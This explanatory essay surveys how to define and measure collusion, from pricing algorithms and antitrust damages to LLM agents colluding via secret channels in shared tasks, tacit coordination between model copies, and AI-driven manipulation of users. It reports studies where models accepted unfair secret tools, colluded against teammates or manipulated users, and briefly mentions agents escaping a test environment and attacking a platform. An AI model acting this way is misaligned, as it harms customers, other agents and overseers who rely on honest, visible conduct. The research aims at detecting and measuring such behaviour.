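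A firm that charges 5 can therefore correctly say that self-interested firms might well have charged 5. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) describe the theory of repeated games as identifying which outcomes can exist, without predicting which one a particular market will reach. The one-shot price is only one of these outcomes, so using it as the baseline needs a better justification than that the firms would have charged it.

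The best argument for using a one-shot game as the baseline is that it leaves no room for rewards and punishments. This removes the mechanism that collusion relies on and leaves everything else in the market unchanged. That is a good reason to use the baseline for measurement, but it is harder to turn into a rule that firms must follow. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites Judge Breyer, who thought it nearly impossible for a court to make a firm ignore how its rivals would respond to its prices.

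A regulator might also want to know whether software makes markets worse. Human sellers collude tacitly too, so *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* uses their behaviour as the baseline for judging pricing algorithms. On that baseline, an algorithm that charges 5 where people would have charged 5 does no additional harm.

### Programs that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on pricing algorithms. The experiment used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the present and future profit from each price, given the prices that both firms charged in the previous period. With two firms and 15 possible prices, the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes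 picks one at random, which it does less often over time. It updates the table after each choice.

The two firms sold similar but not identical products. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and nearly every session ran until neither program's best choices had changed for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the settings they tried. In their main example it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

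Because high profits alone did not show that the programs were colluding, Calvano and colleagues checked what happened when collusion could not work. Programs with no memory could not punish anyone, and they earned only modest gains. When programs gave little weight to the future, the profit gain fell to 16%, and most of that could have come from rounding in the list of allowed prices.

They then took trained pairs of programs and forced one program in each pair to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price by about 13%, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The episode reduced the deviating program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average, and the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.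 After a small forced cut, both programs went on to charge even less than the deviating program just had, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to a resting point.

The forced price cut is what Hammond and colleagues call a post-policy intervention, because the other program's policy was fixed beforehand, without information about the cut. It shows how that program would respond to cheating, which an observer of the market would never see as long as nobody cheated.

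### Collusion or failed learning?

Critics suggested that some algorithms charge high prices only because they have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. Hartline and colleagues cite work by Abada and Lambin that traces seemingly collusive prices to poor exploration. Other researchers found that two identical algorithms can experiment in step, raising and lowering their prices together, so neither learns what it would gain by undercutting the other. Calvano and colleagues themselves had doubts about an earlier experiment in which programs without memory restricted output even more than programs with memory.

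The forced price cuts are good evidence that this explanation does not apply to Calvano and colleagues' own programs. A harder criticism to answer is den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's (2026) argument in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. In the middle of Calvano and colleagues' range of settings, learning took an average of 850,000 periods, which is about 24 years at one price change every 15 minutes.

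According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026), the critics also found that the first alternative pricing rule outperformed Q-learning. They point out that the competitors must all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, and they think this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. If so, existing cartel law would already cover it.

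### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the long training period because they can set sensible prices from the start. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested them in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The researchers instructed each model in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that it collude or retaliate. Each model had access to both firms' past prices but could not otherwise communicate with its rival. Prices quickly rose well above the one-shot Nash level.

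Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected profits. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. The models' written reasoning under the first version also showed more concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset a session to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the session continue. The model then charged substantially more than it had without the replacement. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for the newer model GPT-5.2.

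The way a firm sets up a model can matter as much as the instructions. Bichler and colleagues studied markets in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning algorithms ended up near the one-shot price. Language models that chose a new price every period, after seeing the full record of both firms' prices, kept prices high. But when both sellers' models saw only summaries and chose a set of probabilities for the next 25 periods, prices fell towards the competitive level.

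When two differently designed agents competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other learned to charge a little less. The first then occasionally cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. Both could keep their prices above cost without ever settling on a fixed price, so an index computed from a short stretch of data could be misleading.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies assume identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms use different models, private prompts and different information.

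### Collusion between strangers

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) examined what happens when pricing algorithms meet rivals they did not train with and have little time to adapt. They first trained many pairs of algorithms and sorted them by how well each cooperated with its partner and how well it resisted exploitation. They then matched algorithms from different pairs for 10,000 rounds, or about three months of price changes every 15 minutes. Each firm chose a type of algorithm and how fast it should adapt. They examined whether collusion would survive if both firms made this choice in their own interest.

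Q-learning programs colluded when the firms had equal costs, with a profit-gain index of about 70% in one equilibrium and about 50% in another. Programs that had trained together could exceed 80%, so prior coordination still raised profits. When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, collusion largely disappeared because the lower-cost firm did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of about 76% with a larger difference in costs, but in their experiment both firms had to use the same settings.

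Luo and colleagues also tested language models, over 50 rounds with only four possible prices. GPT-5-mini agents that had seen a history of play against certain cooperative partners earned close to the monopoly profit, and one type of these agents could restore high prices after a long spell of competition. An agent with no such history mostly charged the competitive price. This differs from what Fish and colleagues found with similar prompts. Luo and colleagues could not repeat that experiment because its models were no longer available.

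These experiments show that software can collude without instructions to do so, but they don't support a general estimate of how often it will. The result depends on the firms' costs, the information the programs receive and the opponents they have played before.

### Definitions by outcome and by conduct

Researchers disagree about whether high prices alone count as collusion. Fish and colleagues adopt a broad definition from Abada and others, under which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level even though no human designed them to. This definition is based on outcomes, and its only baseline is the competitive price.

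Calvano and colleagues prefer the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level. This defines collusion by conduct but still uses the competitive price as a baseline. It also needs a second baseline, because a price cut counts as punishment only if the firm would not have made it had its rival kept to the high price.

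Suppose the price is 5 in two markets like the one above, with each firm producing 3.5 units. In the first, if either firm produced more, both would produce 4 units from then on. A firm that raised its output to 4.25 would gain about 0.56 once and lose 1.5 in every later period. In the second, each firm produces 3.5 units whatever happens, because its software never tried anything else. Either firm could gain about 0.56 in every period by producing 4.25, but neither knows it. The index is 0.75 in both markets and customers lose the same amount, but only the first market is collusive by Harrington's definition.

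The definition by outcome is better for deciding whether customers need help. The definition by conduct is better for deciding what kind of help they need, since better software might end the high prices in the second market but would not lower those in the first.

American law is narrower still. Under current case law, firms break the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, only if they have made an agreement, which Hartline and colleagues take to require overt communication. Tacit collusion is lawful by itself. Outside antitrust law, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) bases its definition of collusion on coordinated departures from rules at others' expense. This definition also fits agents that share a task and set no prices.

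### An audit based on regret

Hartline and colleagues propose a test that requires neither a competitive price nor evidence of communication. They treat a seller as non-colluding if it does approximately as well as it could, given what everyone else did. The test uses a quantity called calibrated regret:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit it would have made in that round at price p with its rivals' prices unchanged. The rule σ replaces each price with another, such as "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66". The regret is the average gain from the best such rule. An honest learner makes mistakes at first, but its regret should shrink towards zero.

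The same idea applies when firms choose outputs. At a price of 5, a firm that produces 3.5 units earns 17.5 but could have earned about 18.06 by producing 4.25, so its regret is 0.56. At a price of 4, its regret is zero. The auditor does not need to know in advance that 4 is the competitive price, and can check one firm without evidence about the others' intentions.

This test must hold the rivals' actions fixed. Doing so was useless for judging deception, because a lie works by changing what someone else does, but here it prevents a firm from using the fear of punishment to justify restricting its output. If rivals could respond in the counterfactual, a firm in the first market would have no regret about staying at 3.5 units, since producing more would start a price war. Regret measured this way is called policy regret, and Hartline and colleagues accordingly regard algorithms that minimise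 it as problematic for pricing.

External regret, a weaker measure than calibrated regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. In one example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but both sellers normally charge 0.66. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so calibrated regret detects the high price.

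To calculate regret, the auditor must estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The original method requires the seller's software to give every price some chance of being used in every round and to record those chances. The auditor can then estimate sales at each price from the rounds in which the software chose it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement, since a seller may have good reasons never to try some prices. For those prices, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data, and the seller passes if its regret is low even under this assumption. This protects customers, but a competitive seller that experiments too little may be unable to show that it is not colluding.

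Neither version solves the problem of unknown costs. The auditor knows only a range of possible costs, and a seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in the range. In the market with two firms, a price of 5 is the one-shot Nash price if each unit costs 1.5 to make. The 2025 paper gives a similar example, in which Q-learning sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 when competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, it would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. The software had the correct cost in this example, but a firm can also misreport its costs to lower its estimated regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in the industry before relying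 on the audit.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even when sellers pursue their own profit and nobody threatens anyone. In its model, one seller adopts a learning algorithm that guarantees it almost no external regret, and a second seller then chooses a pricing policy with that algorithm in mind. Both can earn a substantial fraction of the monopoly profit, even if the second seller draws its prices from a fixed probability distribution and never reacts to anything.

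In a simplified example, the sellers have no costs, and every customer buys from the cheaper one at any price up to 1. The second seller charges 1 with probability 0.37. Otherwise it draws a price between 0.37 and 1, from a distribution that gives a rival charging p in this range a 0.37/p chance of being cheaper. The learner then earns 0.37 on average at any price in the range, and a slight change in the distribution makes a price just below 1 its best choice. Once it has learned this, it serves 37% of the customers at nearly 1, and the second seller serves the rest at lower prices. Each earns about 0.37, so customers pay about 0.74 on average, whereas ordinary competition would have brought the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues formally prove only that prices reach a smaller fraction of the monopoly price, but their numerical results suggest a fraction of at least 0.74.

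The second seller is not threatening anyone, so there is no collusion by Harrington's definition. It is also optimising in the ordinary sense, because if it undercut the learner every time, the learner would lower its prices too. But with the learner's prices held fixed, the second seller could have sold to everyone at just under 1, so its calibrated regret is about 0.63. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that their audit would therefore catch it, and that two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while keeping prices above the competitive level.

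The audit works here if it covers every seller. It also shows how far the definition is from the everyday meaning of collusion. The auditor would be accusing one firm of colluding with a rival because of a fixed list of random prices, even though the rival has done nothing wrong and may not know about the list.

### The price customers would have paid

Once a court has found an unlawful agreement, it needs a baseline to calculate damages. The usual measure is the overcharge, which is the actual price minus the "but-for" price, multiplied by the quantity the victims bought. The but-for price is what they would have paid if the firms had not broken the law. American courts then triple the result.

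Suppose the two firms secretly agreed on the price of 5, at which customers bought 7 units. If the but-for price is the one-shot price of 4, the overcharge is 7. If the but-for price is the firms' cost of zero, the overcharge is 35. But the law forbids the agreement, not the high price, so the firms could argue that they would have reached 4.5 lawfully, only by watching each other. If the court accepted that, the overcharge would be 3.5. If the firms could convince the court that they would have reached 5, the overcharge would be zero.

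This argument follows from the rule that tacit collusion is lawful. Awkwardly, it also means that the better two firms are at colluding tacitly, the less they owe for an explicit agreement. A court can reasonably demand strong evidence that they would have succeeded without the agreement, since firms seldom take the legal risk of an agreement they don't need.

The formula also leaves out people who bought nothing. At a price of 4, customers would have bought an eighth unit. Whoever went without it is worse off but paid no overcharge.

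### New law on pricing software

Pricing software makes it harder to prove an agreement, because competitors can send their data to the same vendor without speaking to each other. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement, subject to court approval. It would bar the software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. By then, more than two dozen other defendants had agreed to pay over $141 million to settle a separate case brought by tenants.

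California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommendations. Suppose a vendor withdraws a discount from landlords who override its software. A court may have to decide whether the vendor is making a threat or ending an offer, which depends on whether the baseline includes the discount.

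AB 325 also changes what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a case. American courts have often looked for facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently, which in effect requires plaintiffs to rule out a baseline in which the same prices arose without an agreement. In California, plaintiffs now need to show only that an agreement is plausible. This makes it easier to begin a case, but firms can still defend themselves by showing that they set prices independently.

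Firms may find that defence difficult if they don't understand their own software. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Even if the use of private data is banned, tenants who seek damages still need an estimate of the rent they would otherwise have paid. That rent depends on whether their landlord would have used the same software without the shared data, bought a rival program or set the rent by hand.

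## Collusion among AI agents that share a task

Suppose six AI agents work on one software project, and each picks a ticket (a small job, such as writing a test) from a shared list. An agent scores more points on tickets that suit its skills. Nobody sells anything, so there is no competitive price to use as a baseline. If two agents secretly keep the best tickets for themselves, we have to compare the result with something else, such as the best the team could have done, how the team usually does, or what its designer wanted.

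In this example, the highest total the team could reach is 60.

| What happens | A and B score | The other four score | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary run | 9 each | 9 each | 54 |
| A and B secretly agree to keep the best tickets | 11 each | 7 each | 50 |
| A and B misread the list and happen to take the best tickets | 11 each | 7 each | 50 |
| A and B privately swap two tickets | 11 each | 9 each | 58 |
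| All six approve one another's code without testing it | 10 each | 10 each | 60 |

### Gain at a victim's expense

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) counts joint benefit at a victim's expense as collusion even when it is neither secret nor intended, because the harm is the same. The definition applies to partially observable stochastic games, in which agents act repeatedly, each sees only part of the situation, and chance affects what happens next.

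Let Uⁱ(π) be agent i's expected payoff when the agents follow the policies π. Another set of policies π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π, for at least two colluders and at least one victim, if

Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every colluder j, and Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every victim i.

It is *strongly collusive* if π and π′ are also Nash equilibria. For example, two patient firms might raise the price from 4 to 6 by threatening to punish cheating. If their customers count as players, the firms collude strongly, because both prices are equilibria of the repeated game.

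Relative to the ordinary run, A and B's secret agreement is weakly collusive. But the definition allows any π as the baseline. Suppose that on another day the other four ganged up on A and B and scored 10 each, while A and B scored 6 each. Relative to that day, the ordinary run is weakly collusive, since A and B gain 3 each and the others lose 1 each. Requiring equilibria rules out baselines that some agent would have wanted to abandon, but several may remain.

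The agents also need separate payoffs. If each agent's payoff were the team total, no agent could gain while a teammate lost, so no policy could be collusive. *What counts as defection?* states a related theorem that players have no opportunity to defect if they all share one payoff function.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) applied the weak definition in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They offered language models a secret channel or secret strategic hints during a game, and used runs without the offer as the baseline. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, although the offer described the tools as unfair to other players. They did not test for strong collusion, because language models are not guaranteed to play equilibrium strategies.

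In Liar's Bar, a bluffing game for four players, pairs with the secret channel mostly stopped challenging each other's bluffs. Their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game, while the other two players' fell from 3.89 to 3.06. This clearly fits the definition. Cleanup is harder to classify. Its players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and can freeze a neighbour for five steps. After two players got the secret channel, the other two players' average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32. The pair's own score also fell, from 6.79 to 5.87, so they gained nothing compared with their earlier games. Zeng and Rudzicz still count this as weak collusion, because the pair's cumulative score exceeded its score in the run without tools. It seems odd that the classification should depend on this comparison, when the victims lost almost all their points either way.

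### Harmful actions instead of payoffs

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* raises several objections to Foxabbott and colleagues' definition. The definition requires known utilities, and language models may not have coherent ones. It also implicitly reintroduces intention, since assigning an agent a utility assumes that the agent has goals. Agents may be victims in one round and colluders in the next. The victim may also be outside the group of agents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, built their own communication channels and attacked the platform Hugging Face, without leaving any of the agents worse off.

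Zeng and Rudzicz used the points that a game awards as utilities. This weakens the objection about utilities, because it doesn't require claiming that a model wants the points. The objection about outsiders is stronger, since adding more players to the game only helps if the modeller thought of them beforehand.

The paper's own definition starts with an outside party, such as the platform's operator, who classifies actions as harmful or not. A group colludes if:

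1. its members have communicated, whether directly, through other agents or by observing one another's past actions,
2. they all take the harmful action, and
3. each of them would not have taken it without some communication it received.

The last condition is a but-for test, so it fails when either of two messages would have been enough, as with the two advisers who both lied about the car. In practice the paper drops this condition because checking it means rerunning the agents without the message, which a monitor often cannot do. That leaves only a correlation between talking and acting harmfully. Two agents that discuss the schedule and then each skip a safety check for their own reasons would probably count as colluding. The paper mentions a stricter alternative of requiring that past messages help predict later harmful actions.

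### The best possible run and the ordinary run

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of cooperative tasks for auditing teams of language models. Each task is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which every agent controls some choices and a set of functions scores combinations of them. The team is supposed to maximise the sum of these scores, called the *nominal objective* Fₙ.

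In the ticket task, each agent takes one ticket or none. The nominal objective rewards finished tickets, especially urgent ones. It subtracts an amount for the work, which is larger for agents that lack the right skills or enough time, and a penalty when two agents take the same ticket. The agents choose only once, so a computer can search for the best combination of choices and recompute the score after changing any agent's choice.

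Colluders are a coalition of at least two agents with a hidden objective F꜀. Nakamura and colleagues represent what the coalition pursues as

(1 − λ)Fₙ + λF꜀

where λ is 0 for loyal agents and 1 for agents that ignore the team's task. If the coalition steers the team from a baseline result x* to a result x̃, the collusion has size

Δ = Fₙ(x*) − Fₙ(x̃)

and they call the result "Δ-collusive".

In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues set x* to a run of the same agents under normal operation, with a single public channel. They used this instead of the task's known best answer because imperfect agents fall short of the best answer even without a coalition. Measured against the best answer, the ordinary run has a Δ of 6 and the agreement between A and B has a Δ of 10. These fall to 0 and 4 when the ordinary run is the baseline. The profit-gain index for cartels likewise subtracts what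 firms earn without colluding.

Δ measures the team's loss but not who gained. To find who gained, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have scored by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. Low regret is suspicious here because the colluders have taken the best tickets, whereas in Hartline and colleagues' audit of sellers, high regret is suspicious.

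A harmed agent's regret can be zero because regret is calculated with the other agents' choices held fixed. Suppose agent C scores 6 on its ticket and would have scored 10 on the one that agent A took. If C loses 5 points for taking the same ticket as A, switching would now give it only 5. C's regret is then 0, although A's choice lowered its score by 4.

### Nineteen models with a private channel

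Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents in each team a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. They ran nineteen models on ten random seeds each, and compared each run with a run on the same seed without the private channel. In other runs, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward. A language model also read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

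| Change from the run without a private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

A rise in eleven of nineteen models is weak evidence, because about half would show a rise by chance if the channel did nothing. Across all nineteen, the channel raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), and the average collusion rating rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). So a private channel reliably made the conversations look more collusive but did not reliably make the pair better off.

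GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over 50 seeds, the channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect, and they treat the result as exploratory.

Direct collusion shows up in both messages and actions, hidden collusion only in actions, and attempted collusion only in messages. Agents running Kimi K2 often planned to collude and then picked tickets that did them little good. Letting the colluders choose first made no significant difference, which suggests that they passed over better tickets that were available.

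The control run is an imperfect baseline because a private channel gives two agents more room to talk as well as secrecy. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects. A control that gave the pair an extra channel everyone could read would separate them better.

### Clumsiness, teamwork and sabotage

A and B get the same scores whether they conspire or misread the list, so no measure based on scores alone can tell the two apart. Using an ordinary run as the baseline accounts for the team's usual mistakes but not for an unusual one. It would help to know what A would have done if B had chosen differently. A would have taken the same ticket if it had misread the list, but if it was keeping to a deal, it might have dropped the deal once B broke it.

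Colluders can also be incompetent. In some of the ticket experiments, Nakamura and colleagues had colluders claim authority over their teammates or offer them favours. In the worst cases, these tactics multiplied the colluders' regret by more than 2.6, because they converged on the same ticket. They had clearly tried to collude, but because they were not better off, their conduct was not weakly collusive.

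The private swap can look like collusion on other measures. It helps A and B and hurts nobody, so it is not weakly collusive. Its Δ is −4 relative to the ordinary run but 2 relative to the optimum, which wrongly suggests damage. Coalition advantage would normally rise too, because A and B's regret falls while the others' stays the same. Some of the eleven models whose advantage rose may therefore have used the private channel for good teamwork.

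Monitoring the messages doesn't solve this. Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor that read the private channel and reported any agreement about who would take which ticket, whether or not it affected anyone else. The monitor cut the average advantage of pairs told to collude from 3.80 to 0.42, but it would also have reported the harmless swap.

Their hospital task, in which agents schedule patients and move supplies, shows that Δ and the weak definition can each fail to detect what the other detects. The researchers told some coalitions to favour themselves while leaving the overall result intact. When the coalition included the agent that controlled supplies, the team did about as well as a loyal team, with an overall regret of 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the coalition usually came out ahead. Δ is close to zero in such a case. The researchers told other coalitions to damage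 the overall result even if they did worse themselves, and regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3. Δ detects this damage, but the saboteurs gained nothing, so they did not collude in Foxabbott and colleagues' sense.

### When the victim is not on the team

If all six agents approve untested code, each scores 10 and the team reaches its highest possible total. No agent is harmed, but the customers get the bugs. Δ is 0 when the baseline is the optimum and −6 when it is the ordinary run.

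*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion by the welfare of a third party, which need not be a player. The agents collude if this welfare is lower than in the equilibrium of the one-shot game and they maintain their arrangement by punishing any agent that departs from it. The customers can be the third party, as long as someone can work out what the agents would do in equilibrium. But the definition leaves out agents that approve one another's code without any threat of retaliation. For a shared task, it seems better to keep the third party, drop the punishment requirement, and compare the customers' welfare with their welfare after an ordinary run.

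### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model may not need to communicate to coordinate, because each can predict the other from what it would do itself. People also coordinate without communicating, by choosing an option that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether language models do the same, including models that differ from one another.

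If two copies of a model review each other's code, each might approve everything because it expects the other to do the same. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* defines collusion to include tacit coordination that arises from shared incentives, so this can count. A definition that requires communication excludes it, unless the copies have watched each other's past reviews. Such a definition makes sense for a monitor that reads messages, but not for a customer, who gets the same bugs whether or not the copies communicated.

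The ordinary run is also a less reliable baseline when the agents are copies of the same model. If copies coordinate without a channel, they do so in the ordinary run too, so subtracting one run from the other removes the coordination the auditor is looking for. Most of Nakamura and colleagues' teams consisted of copies of a single model. An auditor could replace one copy with a different model of similar ability, although a close match may be hard to find.

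Even then, a difference need not mean coordination. Two unrelated reviewers that each miss 10% of bugs independently will both miss only 1%, while two copies of the same model may both miss the same 10%. The copies could simply share a blind spot, in which case each would miss those bugs working alone. To separate this from coordination, one could tell a copy that its partner is a different model. A copy with a blind spot would still miss the bugs, but one that had kept quiet about them because it expected its partner to do the same in return would have a reason to start reporting them.

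A related case is a model that rates its own text too highly. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* treats this as a form of collusion, which it defines as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role, caused by interaction with other agents. The baseline is the model's verdict on the same content after it has been paraphrased in unfamiliar words. The post reports that such changes reduce superficial self-preference, but that the bias can be hard to eliminate.

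### What the designer intended

The optimum in *Colosseum* is a norm, a standard of perfect performance that nobody expects the agents to reach. The ordinary run is a counterfactual, because it estimates what these agents would have done without the private channel. But calculating Δ from the ordinary run still requires a norm for scoring the runs, namely the nominal objective, which is the designer's view of what counts as a good result.

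The written objective can also differ from what the designer wanted. In the hospital task, a hospital earns 15 points for each unit of supplies it sends to another hospital, presumably to encourage sharing. Two hospitals that sent each other ten identical boxes of gloves would each earn 150 points and end up with the stock they started with. Δ would be −300 compared with an ordinary run, an apparent improvement.

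The intended outcome can also be a bad one. Suppose a company tells its sales agents to hide a defect, and two of them quietly agree to tell customers about it. They have coordinated against the nominal objective, so Δ is positive, but the customers are better off. A company can reasonably use its own intentions as the norm when checking whether its system is working as planned, but a court deciding whether the agents wronged anyone would need a different norm.

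Zeng and Rudzicz suggest an alternative when they explain why agents should refuse the secret tools. The other players keep following the announced rules and cannot detect that the pair has stopped doing so. The norm is then the set of rules that everyone was told, even if the designer privately hoped for something else. If the agents were told to assign tickets openly, A and B's agreement to keep the best tickets breaks this norm. Their harmless swap also breaks it, although the other four agents lose only the chance to object.

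## Measuring what would have happened otherwise

After people agree on a baseline, they still have to find out what would have happened under it. Suppose the lender whose chatbot invents a ten-minute deadline randomly assigns customers to versions with and without it. Of the customers who see the deadline, 40% borrow, compared with 30% of those who don't. The trial shows that the false deadline raises borrowing by 10 percentage points, but it doesn't show how many customers the deadline swayed or which ones.

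### What an average leaves open

The deadline may have persuaded 10% of customers and had no effect on anyone else. But it may also have annoyed some people into leaving. In the extreme case, the 30% who would have borrowed anyway all leave when they see the deadline, and a different 40% borrow only because of it. Both stories fit the trial, because each customer saw only one version. In general, if a share p₁ of people comply with an influence and a share p₀ comply without it, the share who comply only because of it lies between

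max(0, p₁ − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

which here means between 10% and 40%. If we also count the customers it drove away, the deadline changed the decisions of between 10% and 70%.

This range matters to a borrower who sues, but not to a regulator who wants to know whether false deadlines increase borrowing. Of every 40 people who borrowed after seeing the deadline, between 10 and 40 would not have borrowed without it. The chance that the deadline caused any one of them to borrow is therefore between 25% and 100%, so a court can't determine from the trial whether it probably did.

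Even an average effect of zero proves little about individuals. In an example from *What's the Harm?* (2022), half of the users shown the old version of a website click, and so do half of those shown the new version. The change may affect nobody, or it may cause half the users to click and stop the other half from clicking.

The quickest way to narrow the range is to assume monotonicity, which here means that the deadline drives nobody away. The answer is then exactly 10%. But customers often dislike pressure, so the assumption needs evidence.

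Information about the customers can supply some. Suppose half of them have never borrowed before, and 80% of this group borrow with the deadline and 40% without it. In the experienced half, nobody borrows with the deadline and 20% do without it. The formula gives 40% to 60% for the first group and zero for the second, so the deadline persuaded between 20% and 30% of all customers. The monotonicity assumption would have given 10%, which is too low. *What's the Harm?* derives the tightest possible bounds of this kind and shows how to estimate them from data.

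Records of what people choose for themselves can also help. Suppose customers can normally pick a page with the countdown or a plain one. Half pick each, and 80% of those who pick the countdown borrow, compared with 60% of those who pick the plain page. People who would pick the countdown then account for all of the 40% who borrowed with it in the trial, because half of 80% is 40%. Likewise, people who would pick the plain page account for all of the 30% who borrowed with that page. Neither group ever borrows from the page it would not pick, so the countdown persuaded exactly 40% of customers.

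Such a precise answer should arouse suspicion. Sarvet and Stensrud discuss a medical example in which trial data alone are consistent with no patients being harmed, but adding non-experimental data fixes the share harmed at 21%. They attribute this precision to hidden determinism in the example, much like that of the customers who never borrow from the wrong page.

When an agent doesn't know the causal model and so can't calculate the exact harm, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the upper bound on harm. This is safe, but it can fail to distinguish between more and less harmful actions. In their example of two treatments with the same survival rate, the upper bound is 20% for both, so a cautious agent would have no reason to prefer the less harmful one.

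### What the control group gets

A trial measures an influence against whatever the control group experiences, so choosing a control group means choosing a baseline. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered hypothetical financial or emotional decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and discussed them with one of three AI assistants. A neutral assistant tried to benefit the user, a manipulative one had a hidden aim, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

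In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one, a gap of 33 points. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a gap of 26.5.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The psychological tactics had almost no additional effect.

But the neutral assistant also helped people. In the financial scenarios, people who talked to it switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the manipulative assistant. The gap in harmful choices may therefore include both harm the manipulative assistant did and harm the neutral one prevented, and separating the two would require a group with no assistant. The same group would be needed to find out whether users would have been better off without AI, though the neutral assistant is a good baseline for a user who was promised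 honest advice, just as an honest seller was for the buyer of the used car.

Researchers also cannot replace the control group by asking people whether an assistant served them well. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants considered the manipulative assistant helpful.

In a larger set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) measured people's agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. The apparent effect of the same kind of AI persuader differed greatly depending on the alternative it was compared with.

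| AI persuader compared with | Extra shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| A neutral chat about a non-political topic | 13.9 |
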